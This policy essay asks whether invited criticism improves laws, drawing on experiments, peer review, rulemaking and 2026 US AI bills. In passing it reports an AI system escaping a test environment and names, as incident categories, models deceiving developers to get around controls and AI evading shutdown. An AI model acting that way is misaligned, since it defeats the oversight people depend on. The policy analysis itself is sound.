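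Parts of other proposals have become law, but the conferences are usually not the best explanation. Britain's Child Trust Fund gave each child born from September 2002 a voucher, typically worth £250, to invest until the age of 18. It resembled a smaller version of the grant that Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott wanted to give every young American. But the British government had announced the idea in 2001, a year before the conference on their plan, and it closed the scheme to new children in 2011. Spain gave mothers and fathers equal, non-transferable parental leave in 2021, which was one aim of the 2006 manuscript on gender but also of a long Spanish campaign. The proposal for participatory government is different because Archon Fung and Wright based their model on experiments that cities had already begun.

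This record is only weak evidence that the reviews failed. Wright chose proposals that no parliament was close to passing, and he cared more about whether they would work than about when they would pass. A harsh and accurate review might also have stopped a bad idea, in which case the lack of a law would be a success. The sortition authors accepted a slower path partly because their critics feared an early disaster.

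However, the critics' accuracy remains almost untested. A prediction that a rule will fail can be checked only if someone adopts the rule. After three decades of conferences, there is no list of the faults the reviewers caught, the faults they missed and the false alarms they raised. Owen and Smith may have been right about the lobbyists, but nobody can tell because no chamber of the kind proposed has ever existed.

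## Does outside criticism improve plans and rules?

Outside criticism makes people think harder about a plan and improves documents modestly, but there is little evidence that it leads to better laws. Psychologists can give the same problem to groups with and without a critic and compare the results, which was never possible at the Real Utopias conferences. Scholars of regulation have a harder job because nobody can observe how a rule would have worked without the comments on it.

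### Assigned critics and real opponents

Managers who worry that a group will agree too quickly sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured plan without necessarily believing the arguments. Dialectical inquiry is a related technique in which someone builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions and the group debates both plans. Experimenters compare these techniques with the usual practice of accepting an expert's recommendation unchallenged.

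In a 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments, the management scholar Charles Schwenk found that individuals who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who did not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Valacich and Schwenk reported in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that, in more than 20 years of research, both techniques had improved group performance compared with methods without built-in conflict. Opposition therefore seems to help even when it is artificial.

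The psychologist Charlan Nemeth wanted to know whether sincere opposition does more than a devil's advocate. In one of her experiments, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), participants judged how much compensation to award in a case. They read arguments that seemed to come from other participants but were written in advance by the experimenters. On the first ballot, each participant learned that two others also favoured a low award. In some groups a third person, B, argued for a high one. Some participants believed B was sincere, while others knew the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts, and the researchers separated the original ones from paraphrases of what others had written.

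The role-playing devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then tested whether this happened because nobody knew what the advocate really believed. They compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one who privately agreed with the assigned argument, one who disagreed with it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than those who faced any of the advocates.

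For a review of legislation, the most relevant case is the advocate who agreed with the assigned argument. The role alone seems to have weakened the effect, even though the advocate was sincere. A committee that invites a real opponent of licensing and introduces her as the official critic could lose part of the benefit of inviting her. Asking a friendly scholar to imagine the opponent's case would be even worse. The committee would do better to ask the opponent for her own view and let her choose what to criticize.

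In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explained that people cannot properly argue with someone who is only playing a part. She also said that a majority's power comes from its unanimity, so a single dissenter, even a mistaken one, frees other people to say what they think. This is a good reason to include a critic whom a bill's sponsors consider wrong.

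But Nemeth and her colleagues counted thoughts and solutions, and a person can have many original thoughts about a case and still decide it badly. The participants also had nothing to lose, unlike lobbyists and campaigners, whose disagreements are often bitter. De Dreu and Weingart cite research in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed beforehand, but they say the benefit disappears quickly as conflict becomes more intense. Their own meta-analysis of working teams found a correlation of about −0.23 between disagreement over the task and performance. A larger 2012 meta-analysis of 116 studies, by Frank de Wit and colleagues, found an average correlation close to zero. Neither figure proves that disagreement does harm, because teams that are failing may also argue more. Together they suggest that disagreement helps only under some conditions.

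De Dreu and Weingart also mention studies by John Hollenbeck and colleagues, which found that, all else equal, the members who added most to a team's decisions were those whose recommendations were weakly, negatively or not at all correlated with their teammates'. Members who nearly always agreed with the rest were largely redundant. The 14 respondents on sortition all saw some use for lotteries in politics, so on this evidence they probably contributed less than 14 more varied critics would have.

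### What peer review does to a manuscript

Among procedures that researchers have tested in trials, journal peer review most resembles the Real Utopias method. An editor sends a manuscript to invited critics, who write reports, and the authors revise. Steven Goodman and colleagues (1994) had experts score 111 papers before and after review and editing at the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Scores improved on 33 of 34 points, most clearly where authors had to admit the limits of a study or tone down its conclusions. The gains were small, and the study had no comparison group, so the researchers could not separate the reviewers' contribution from the editors'.

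Erik Cobo and colleagues (2011) ran a randomised trial at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*. They assigned 41 papers to ordinary review and 51 to ordinary review plus an extra reviewer, who checked the paper against a standard checklist of what a medical article should report. Assessors then rated the papers on a five-point scale without knowing which had received the extra review. Papers with the extra review scored 0.25 points higher (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.54), a difference that could be due to chance. Of these papers, 43 percent improved on their first version, compared with 20 percent of the others. Authors followed the ordinary reviewers' suggestions more closely than those based on the checklist.

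A critic with a checklist may therefore find omissions that other experts miss, which could help with a bill that has hundreds of clauses. Every paper also had ordinary reviewers, so the trial tested only the effect of an additional review. It measured how well authors reported their research, which doesn't show whether the research was well designed.

Critics can also miss most of the faults in a text. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. On the first paper, the average reviewer found 2.58 of the nine. Training the reviewers made little difference.

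This is an argument for inviting many critics. If each critic had an independent 29 percent chance of noticing a given fault, ten critics would all miss it only about 3 percent of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, because some faults are hard for everyone to notice and critics with the same training overlook the same things. Still, 15 or 20 critics should find far more faults than two or three would, if they differ enough.

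### Whose comments change American rules?

Most US federal regulations go through notice and comment. An agency publishes a proposed rule, usually accepts comments from anyone for a month or two, and then issues a final rule with answers to the significant comments. A court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. This gives commenters a power that Wright's critics lacked.

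Some comments change rules. Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined more than 30 rules issued between 1994 and 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. Business commenters had an important influence on the final text, while other commenters did not. The influence of business also grew as its share of the comments rose. In what appears to be the same research, businesses sent 57 percent of the comments, governments 19 percent, and everyone else 22 percent, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation.

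Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters found a similar imbalance in 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic substances. *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that the regulated firms sent the vast majority of detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials. Groups representing the people the rules would protect sent only a few general comments. According to the article, the courts are partly to blame, because agencies have to answer detailed objections to survive a lawsuit and so give more attention to anyone who can afford to write them.

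These researchers measured whether a rule moved in the direction commenters wanted, not whether it improved. A chemical company may point out that a monitoring device does not work below freezing, and the agency is right to fix that. The same company may also persuade the agency to double a safe limit on poor evidence. Both changes would count as influence. Businesses often know most about how a rule would work in practice, so part of their success may reflect better information. But that does not explain why so little comment comes from the other side.

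Later research is slightly more encouraging for other groups. Maraam Dwidar, interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies do change rules in response to interest groups, especially coalitions of different kinds of organisation. An official may reasonably give more weight to a point on which a trade association and a consumer group agree. In the same programme, Rachel Augustine Potter described how agencies protect themselves from pressure by writing complicated proposals and keeping the process short. These tactics also shield officials from honest criticism.

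The number of comments seems to matter less than their detail. Advocacy groups organise most mass comment campaigns and concentrate them on a small portion of rules. They may also campaign where they expect to win, which makes it hard to tell whether a campaign changed anything. In *Policy Influence*, a study of such campaigns, lobbying coalitions did better when they mobilised more members of Congress. Those members sided disproportionately with coalitions led by private interests, while public-interest groups ran most of the mass campaigns.

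Fake comments make comment counts even less useful. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality rules were fake. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on an Idaho proposal about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, and submitted them to the federal website. They made up more than half of all the comments on the proposal. When Weiss asked people to tell them from comments written by humans, they did no better than chance.

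Weiss's model was primitive by the standards of 2026. An agency can ignore a million copies of one slogan because it has to answer points, not count votes. A thousand different technical objections, each plausible enough to need an answer, would take far more time to handle. Inviting a limited number of named critics avoids this problem, but it also excludes uninvited people who have noticed something important.

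### The European Commission's own critics

The European Union has a standing body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, that critiques proposals before the Commission adopts them. When a Commission department plans a major law, it usually has to write an impact assessment, which sets out the problem, compares possible responses and estimates their costs and benefits. The Board examines the draft assessment and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with reservations, or negative.

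A department that receives a negative opinion from the Board must revise the assessment and submit it again. After two negative opinions, only the vice-president responsible for relations with other EU institutions can put the proposal to the commissioners. The European Commission's Board has nine full-time members: a director-general as chair, four other senior officials and four experts from outside. They serve three years and cannot be reappointed, which reduces the temptation to please the people they review. The Board judges the analysis and has no say over a policy's objectives. In Wright's terms, it can question whether a proposal is viable but must accept its desirability.

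The Regulatory Scrutiny Board often rejects drafts. *Better regulation in the European Union needs a fresh start* (2026), a policy brief from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, reports that about 40 percent of the impact assessments submitted received negative opinions, citing Commission figures from 2023. The Board examined 50 assessments that year, according to its *RSB Annual Report 2023*. It examined only three in 2024, as the Commission's term was ending, and considered that too few to show a trend.

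Drafts that reviewers reject can get a better opinion after revision. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation* records that the plan to revise the EU's disclosure rules for sustainable investments needed a second opinion, which was positive with reservations. The Board's annual report for 2025 compares the average quality of assessments at first submission, at second submission and when the Commission's departments later consult one another. In Britain, departments reviewed by the similar Regulatory Policy Committee have also scored much better after revising. In both systems, however, the same reviewers score the revised version, so a department can raise its score by doing what they asked, whether or not the law will work any better.

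There is some evidence that having to resubmit matters. The Board also reviews evaluations, in which the Commission looks back at how an existing law has worked. After a negative opinion, a department may publish an evaluation without resubmitting it. In 2023 the quality of impact assessments roughly held steady while negative opinions on evaluations increased. Evaluations reached their lowest quality on record in 2024, according to *EU conference shows the need to improve quality of evaluations* (2025), a report by Regelrådet, Sweden's council on better regulation. The comparison is suggestive at best, because departments may care less about old laws than new ones.

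Two laws on corporate sustainability offer a rare chance to compare critics' warnings with later events. The Commission proposed a law on company reporting in 2021 and a law requiring large firms to check their suppliers for abuses in 2022. According to Bruegel, the Board warned that the case for the laws was weak, that their effect on small companies needed more analysis, and that the thresholds in different laws did not match. The Board approved the reporting law with reservations. It gave the suppliers law two negative opinions, but the Commission proposed it anyway. In February 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the suppliers law by a year, exempting smaller companies from the reporting law, aligning the two laws' thresholds and simplifying the reporting standard.

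The Board identified the problems about four years before the Commission acted on them. This is probably the best evidence that official critics can foresee trouble in a law. However, the Commission was also responding to pressure from business, and a government may retreat from a sound law because it is unpopular. We would also need to know how often the Board warned of problems that never occurred.

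Many proposals never reach the Board. The Council of the European Union's *Handling of impact assessments within the Council* (2026) reports that only 38 of the 116 proposals made under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure in 2025 came with an impact assessment. The Commission attributes many of the gaps to urgency. None of the 741 more detailed implementing and delegated acts published that year had an impact assessment. The Council, where national governments amend the Commission's proposals, has had a procedure for assessing its own major amendments since 2017 but has never used it. A clause that ministers add late in the negotiations can therefore become law without organised criticism.

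The Commission loosened the procedure further in April 2026 with *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026). The Board now gives recommendations on urgent proposals instead of grading the assessment (Verfassungsblog, 2026). In exceptional circumstances, the commissioner for better regulation may waive the assessment, the consultation and the Board's review. The Board's 2026 opinion on a package of energy label changes was marked "Not qualified" where a grade used to appear. Supporters of AI safety laws usually call them urgent, so future proposals could easily qualify for the weaker review.

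### Worried and unworried forecasters

The most relevant experiment for AI policy brought together people who disagreed about whether AI could destroy humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran it in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work jointly on a question and try to agree on what evidence would settle it. The Institute wanted to know why specialists and generalist forecasters had differed widely over AI risk in a forecasting tournament the year before.

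The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes 22 participants, split evenly between a concerned group and a sceptical one. The concerned participants were all specialists. The sceptics were two specialists and nine superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, both more than most critics of a bill would spend reviewing it.

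The two sides hardly changed their estimates. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. The Institute defined existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse nearly as bad.

It then looked for the reasons. The participants seemed to understand one another's arguments, so misunderstanding explained little. The groups also largely agreed about how capable AI would become. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would happen after that, including how fast the change would come, whether AI systems would pursue harmful goals, and whether people would be able to stop them. The sceptics also gave more weight to humanity's long history of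 survival and wanted strong evidence before expecting anything different.

The participants searched for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that learning the answer should, on average, close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The groups were much closer when the Institute asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40 percent.

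*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) reported the results in the journal *Risk Analysis*. There were 22 participants, and most of the concerned ones were referred by the project's funder or by people in the effective altruism movement, so the results are weak evidence about specialists in general. AI has also advanced enormously since 2023, and the same people might give different forecasts today. But *Why They Disagree*, a later working paper from the business school INSEAD, found a similar source of disagreement in discussions of AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast. It traced the dispute over existential risk to beliefs about cause and effect, in particular whether designers can control what emerges from a complex system.

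Participants in other adversarial collaborations report that more minds changed. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in one. About 34 percent said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said that nobody's had, and about 41 percent gave complicated answers. One scholar said that the studies had shown when each side's intuition held. These scholars could usually test the disputed point with an experiment, whereas the AI forecasters were arguing about what would happen over the rest of the century.

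Legislators who invite both sides to review an AI bill should therefore not expect them to agree on whether the danger justifies the law. They might still agree on narrower matters. For example, a sceptic and a worried specialist could both see that a company can avoid a rule by moving its training abroad, because that does not depend on the chance of extinction. The Institute did not test this, since it asked participants about risks, not the wording of laws.

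### Which parts of the procedure have evidence behind them?

The procedures differ in how they find critics and in what happens to the criticism.

| Procedure | Who are the critics? | Do they see one another's critiques? | Do they discuss them? | Must anyone reply? | What becomes public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Utopias | Scholars and activists whom the organisers invite | Yes, before they meet | For about three days, usually in person | By custom, the author | Proposal, selected critiques and usually a reply |
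| Journal peer review | Experts whom the editor invites | Usually not before writing | Rarely | Authors answer to the editor | Usually just the revised paper |
| Notice and comment | Anyone who wishes | Yes, once the agency posts them | Sometimes at a hearing | The agency, on significant points | Comments and the agency's answers |
| Regulatory Scrutiny Board | Nine members whom the Commission appoints | They issue a single opinion | Yes, within the Board | The department must revise after a negative opinion | Assessment and opinion, once the Commission adopts the proposal |
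| AI-risk collaboration | People whom researchers recruit from both sides | Yes | Online and by video | No formal duty | A report on the forecasts and arguments |

Choosing the critics is the best-supported part of the method, provided they are chosen for their differences. Nemeth's experiments support inviting people who really disagree, and the research on American rules shows who takes part when nobody is invited. Organisers who invited only their friends could end up with a narrower group than an open call would attract.

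The case for a duty to reply is weaker but still reasonable. American agencies take detailed comments seriously partly because a court may ask how they responded, and European departments have to revise a rejected assessment. But the American experience also shows that a duty to answer everything favors whoever can afford to write the most. Limiting the number and length of critiques would reduce that advantage. In Wright's procedure, authors replied only by custom, and a legislature would need to strengthen that part most.

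None of these studies compared critics who read one another's essays with critics who did not, so only common sense supports having critics exchange essays before they meet. Wright's critics wrote their first drafts before meeting, so those drafts were at least independent, and Hollenbeck's results suggest that such independence is valuable.

No one has shown that critics of a proposal need to meet in person. Harry Brighouse learned at the gender conference that a disagreement over parental leave depended on a prediction about men. The Institute's forecasters traced the source of their own disagreement in much the same way without meeting in person. For a bill that may change within weeks, a video call would save time and travel, and there is no good evidence that it would make the review much worse.

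Publishing the critiques may make them slower to write and reviewers harder to recruit. In a randomised trial at the *British Medical Journal*, Susan van Rooyen and colleagues (2010) told some reviewers that their signed reports might appear online. These reports were no better or worse than the others, but they took longer to write, and many of the people invited refused to take part. Officials and company engineers would probably be at least as reluctant to criticise a bill under their own names. However, publication would let legislators and voters see which objections the sponsors had left unanswered, a benefit the trial did not measure.

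## How have draft AI rules been put before critics so far?

Lawmakers have mostly opened their draft AI rules to public comment and then revised them in private. The most complete American example is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that two members of the House of Representatives released on 4 June 2026. Seven weeks later they introduced its core as a much shorter bill, and in November one of them began rewriting that bill.

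Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Two more members from each party backed its release. The announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), asked stakeholders, experts and the public for feedback to strengthen the bill before its introduction. It set no deadline for comments and did not promise to publish or answer them.

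The draft was already a compromise between Obernolte and Trahan, who wrote it. Obernolte had supported a 2025 plan to stop states enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something*, a critique for the Institute for Law and AI, that Obernolte then spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan agreed after the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. Trahan got federal oversight of frontier models and Obernolte got preemption, so a critic who objected to either part was also objecting to the deal.

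### Audits in exchange for preemption

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) covered companies that had trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had yearly revenue above $50 million. Those with revenue above $500 million counted as large developers. According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. A catastrophic risk meant a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a model that helped make weapons, committed serious crimes without supervision or escaped control.

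The auditors, called "independent verification organisations", would need a licence from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department. They would check whether a company had obeyed the act and whether its safeguards were good enough. The draft defined safeguards as good enough if, with them in place, a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Two honest auditors could easily disagree about that, because the definition gives no way to weigh a new medicine against a small chance of an epidemic.

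American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* makes clear that the Act required only the auditors to get permission to operate and did not create a licensing regime for AI models.

In return, states would have lost the power to enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model for three years. Development included choosing training goals, training the model and testing it before release. States could still have applied general laws, such as product liability law, and regulated what happened after release. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the federal transparency and audit duties would also have lapsed after three years.

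### Who objected, and to what?

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. *STATEMENT* (2026), from their House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. The commission named no clause it wanted changed, so its statement did not help drafters revise the text, though the sponsors did learn from it that they were short of votes.

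State legislators were more specific. On 16 June, 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They argued that the clause would limit their ability to act while AI was advancing quickly. Such similar numbers from both parties are unusual for a technology bill and suggest that the objection was not just partisan, though legislators can be expected to defend their own powers.

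Groups concerned with AI safety mostly liked the bill's federal duties but disliked its displacement of state laws. Bullock thought an overwhelming majority of them would support the bill, or at least stop opposing it, if it displaced only the state laws it replaced with equivalent federal ones. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written.

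Bullock's critique is the closest this episode comes to a Real Utopias response essay. Bullock works out how a court would interpret "specifically regulating", a phrase no existing preemption law uses. It is narrower than "relating to", which would cover any state law with a connection to AI, but broader than "expressly regulates", which would cover only laws that name AI development as their subject. Courts interpreting similar wording have looked at a state law's effect, whatever its label. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do.

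By the same reasoning, the draft could override a state law about how chatbots treat children if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock listed laws in Texas, California and Colorado that the draft would almost certainly override, and classed child-safety laws such as Idaho's as uncertain. Bullock thought the bigger loss would be the laws that states had not yet written but would want by 2028 or 2029, when the models would be more dangerous.

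The critique also found two narrower faults. The draft protected employees who reported a breach of federal law, but not those who reported a serious danger that was legal. It also required companies to hire an auditor and open their records, but did not make clear what would happen to a company that ignored the auditor's findings. Trahan's office indicated that it might fix both.

Industry's position is harder to establish. Maldonado (2026), in *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, a statement for the Center for Data Innovation, praised the licensed auditors and the single federal standard but wanted better details. The American Action Forum doubted that anyone could clearly separate development from deployment, since companies keep modifying their models after release. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, has long wanted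 one national rulebook. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the association estimates, based on its own assumptions, that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. It was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the later bill, but that does not show that it objected. Companies can also talk to congressional staff in private, so the public record probably understates their part.

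### What changed by July

The sponsors introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It had nine sections, down from 45 in the draft. In a release collected by Capitol Releases, Trahan's office credited the changes to seven weeks of stakeholder feedback. AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, praised the sponsors' "substantial engagement and feedback" in *What They're Saying*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Both had reasons to present the process favourably, and neither linked a particular comment to a particular change.

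The explanations in the table are therefore inferences from timing, wording and motive. Trahan's office had not published the full text of the November revision by the end of that month, and the table includes only its change to preemption.

| Provision | Draft, 4 June | FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Trahan's revision, 19 November | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Any that specifically regulate AI development | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Stronger state laws survive | Written criticism in July, the midterms in November |
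| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date in the sponsors' summary | – | Perhaps bargaining |
| Developers covered | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $50 million in revenue | Anyone over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | – | Perhaps criticism, but whose is unclear |
| Licensed auditor judges the safeguards of | Large developers | Only the very largest | – | Perhaps bargaining |
| Incidents to report | Include any failure of safeguards | Include deception of the developer, but not every failure | – | Borrowing from California |
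| Power to halt a model | None | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | – | Events in June and July |
| Whistleblowers | Some protection | None | – | Probably committee boundaries |
| Regulator | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A new under secretary of commerce | – | The record cannot tell |

The change in the first row is the one that written criticism is most likely to have influenced. Bullock had asked that federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports displace only state rules on those subjects, and the July clause covers the same three. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the clause's targets as the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which Bullock had also discussed. But other people were pressing for narrower preemption too, and some commentators had already read the June draft as that narrow, so the sponsors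 may have been clarifying their intention as much as changing their minds.

The June clause was a broad, temporary ban. The July clause is narrower, and the sponsors' summary gives no end date for it. Obernolte may have accepted a narrower ban in return for a permanent one, though the public documents do not show who asked for the trade.

The change in coverage closed a gap in the June text, under which a company with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could have trained a frontier model without having to report to anyone. The July bill applied the basic duties to every developer above the computing threshold and based the heavier ones on spending as well as revenue. Any careful reader could have found the gap by considering how the draft applied to a well-funded start-up. A critic may have pointed it out to the sponsors, or their own staff may have noticed it.

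Their changes expanded the audit requirements in some ways and relaxed them in others. The July bill extended a yearly compliance audit to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. But that auditor would need no federal licence and would check only whether the company had followed its own plan. A licensed organisation would judge whether the plan was any good, but only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Smaller developers would have wanted this relief, but the bill would look the same if a critic had sincerely argued that the few qualified auditors should concentrate on the most dangerous models.

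Judging by the wording, the drafters seem to have based the new list of incidents on California's SB 53, which had already passed, rather than on criticism or bargaining. The June version would have required a company to report any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which could have included every time a user tricked a chatbot. In July the sponsors replaced this with harm from a catastrophic risk, and added cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Both phrases closely follow SB 53.

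Two incidents best explain the emergency power in the July bill. On 12 June, eight days after the draft came out, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and Anthropic withdrew it from everyone. Bullock complained that officials had improvised with powers designed for other purposes and had given the company no due process. The bill would let the commerce secretary restrict a model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding, and the developer could demand a quick hearing. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. These terms look very much like a response to the June ban. In the week the bill was introduced, news broke that an AI system had escaped from a test environment. Erin Houchin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors,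 cited the escape in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Bullock explained what was wrong with improvising, but the two incidents probably did more to persuade legislators that they needed an emergency power at all.

### Faults that survived the comments

The sponsors removed the whistleblower section instead of fixing it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that employees now had no route for reporting violations. The removal probably had little to do with the section's merits. Trahan's office described the bill as the "Commerce-focused portions" of the draft, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* shows that the House sent the bill to the committees on commerce and science. Protecting employees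 from retaliation is normally a matter for a different committee, whose involvement would have slowed the bill. If that is what happened, the division of work among House committees prevented a fix, even though Bullock was right about the fault and Trahan's office was willing to correct it.

The bill only partly addresses Bullock's complaint about ignored auditors. A licensed auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could then act. For lesser dangers, the sponsors' summary lists no duty for the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations. The bill lets an auditor keep its licence after a failure if it shows that it recommended adequate corrections and the developer did not make them. This protects the auditor's reputation, but the public would still be exposed to the uncorrected model.

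Some plainer mistakes also got through. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) numbers its definitions from 1 to 22, but later sections refer to them by letter, so a reader has to work out that "subsection (l)" means paragraph 12. The bill also lets the under secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though it requires the same official to take account of more efficient algorithms, which let developers build an equally capable model with less computing. A dangerous model could therefore fall below the threshold, and the under secretary would be unable to lower it to cover that model.

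The numbering is a clerical error that a court would probably disregard. The one-way threshold is a design flaw of the kind critics find when asked to review a text clause by clause. An open call for feedback tends to attract people to the clauses that already worry them, in this case those on preemption.

### After the midterms

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reports that the revision turns the preemption clause into a floor, so state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. This is close to what the 203 state legislators wanted in June. The technology industry would lose most of what it hoped to gain, since a company would again have to follow the strictest state's law.

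The Democrats had won the House about two weeks earlier, which explains the timing better than the critics' arguments do. Trahan had been hearing the case against preemption for five months, and in July, when she needed Obernolte and a Republican House, she narrowed the clause but kept it. Axios had predicted in June that a Democratic majority would probably use the party's own framework instead of a bipartisan deal, so by November Trahan had a strong reason to make her bill acceptable to Democrats.

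But the election did not determine what the clause said, and without the earlier objections Trahan might not have known which concession would matter most. She may already have been moving in this direction. Her office had called the support of Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns on technology policy, "critical" to building a broader coalition. It is unclear whether Obernolte accepts the revision. The announcement, as Targeted News Service reproduced it, calls the bill "her updated" act. The July version was still in committee and will expire when the Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors, or Trahan alone, will have to start again.

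### Europe's code of practice

The European Union tried a more organised process. Its 2024 AI Act put duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models and called for a code of practice explaining how to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can more easily show that they obey the law.

The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to chair four working groups and write the code of practice. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the opening meeting in September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, took written comments on each, and met with participants between drafts. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline and three weeks before the duties began to apply.

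Publishing several drafts let outsiders see what changed between them. The third draft had 18 commitments, 16 of which applied only to the most capable models. The final code had 12, including 10 for those models. The third draft also moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that companies had to assess to those they could consider. Civil society groups protested, and the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders left the process because it thought the code did too little to protect reliable information. The final code still required companies to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

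Some critics concluded that the companies won these changes. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants were limited to written comments and large online meetings. The Commission's defence was that the providers would have to carry out the code and knew things about testing models that nobody else did. That is a reason for meeting them, but it hardly explains why their critics should not have attended the workshops to dispute what they said.

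Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and hundreds of organisations wrote at once. The chairs could not answer each of them, and few participants can have read more than a handful of the other submissions. A commenter whose suggestion did not appear in the next draft could not tell whether the chairs had rejected it or never considered it.

### California's report, and a company's blueprint

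California invited criticism of the principles behind AI regulation before it settled on the wording of a law. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill, and asked three experts for advice: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published a draft report on 18 March 2025, took comments for three weeks and issued the final version on 17 June.

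The group kept its main recommendations, including more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. It also added evidence, warning in the final report that signs of models helping novices towards biological and other weapons had grown since the March draft. New tests by the AI companies explain that change at least as well as the public comments do.

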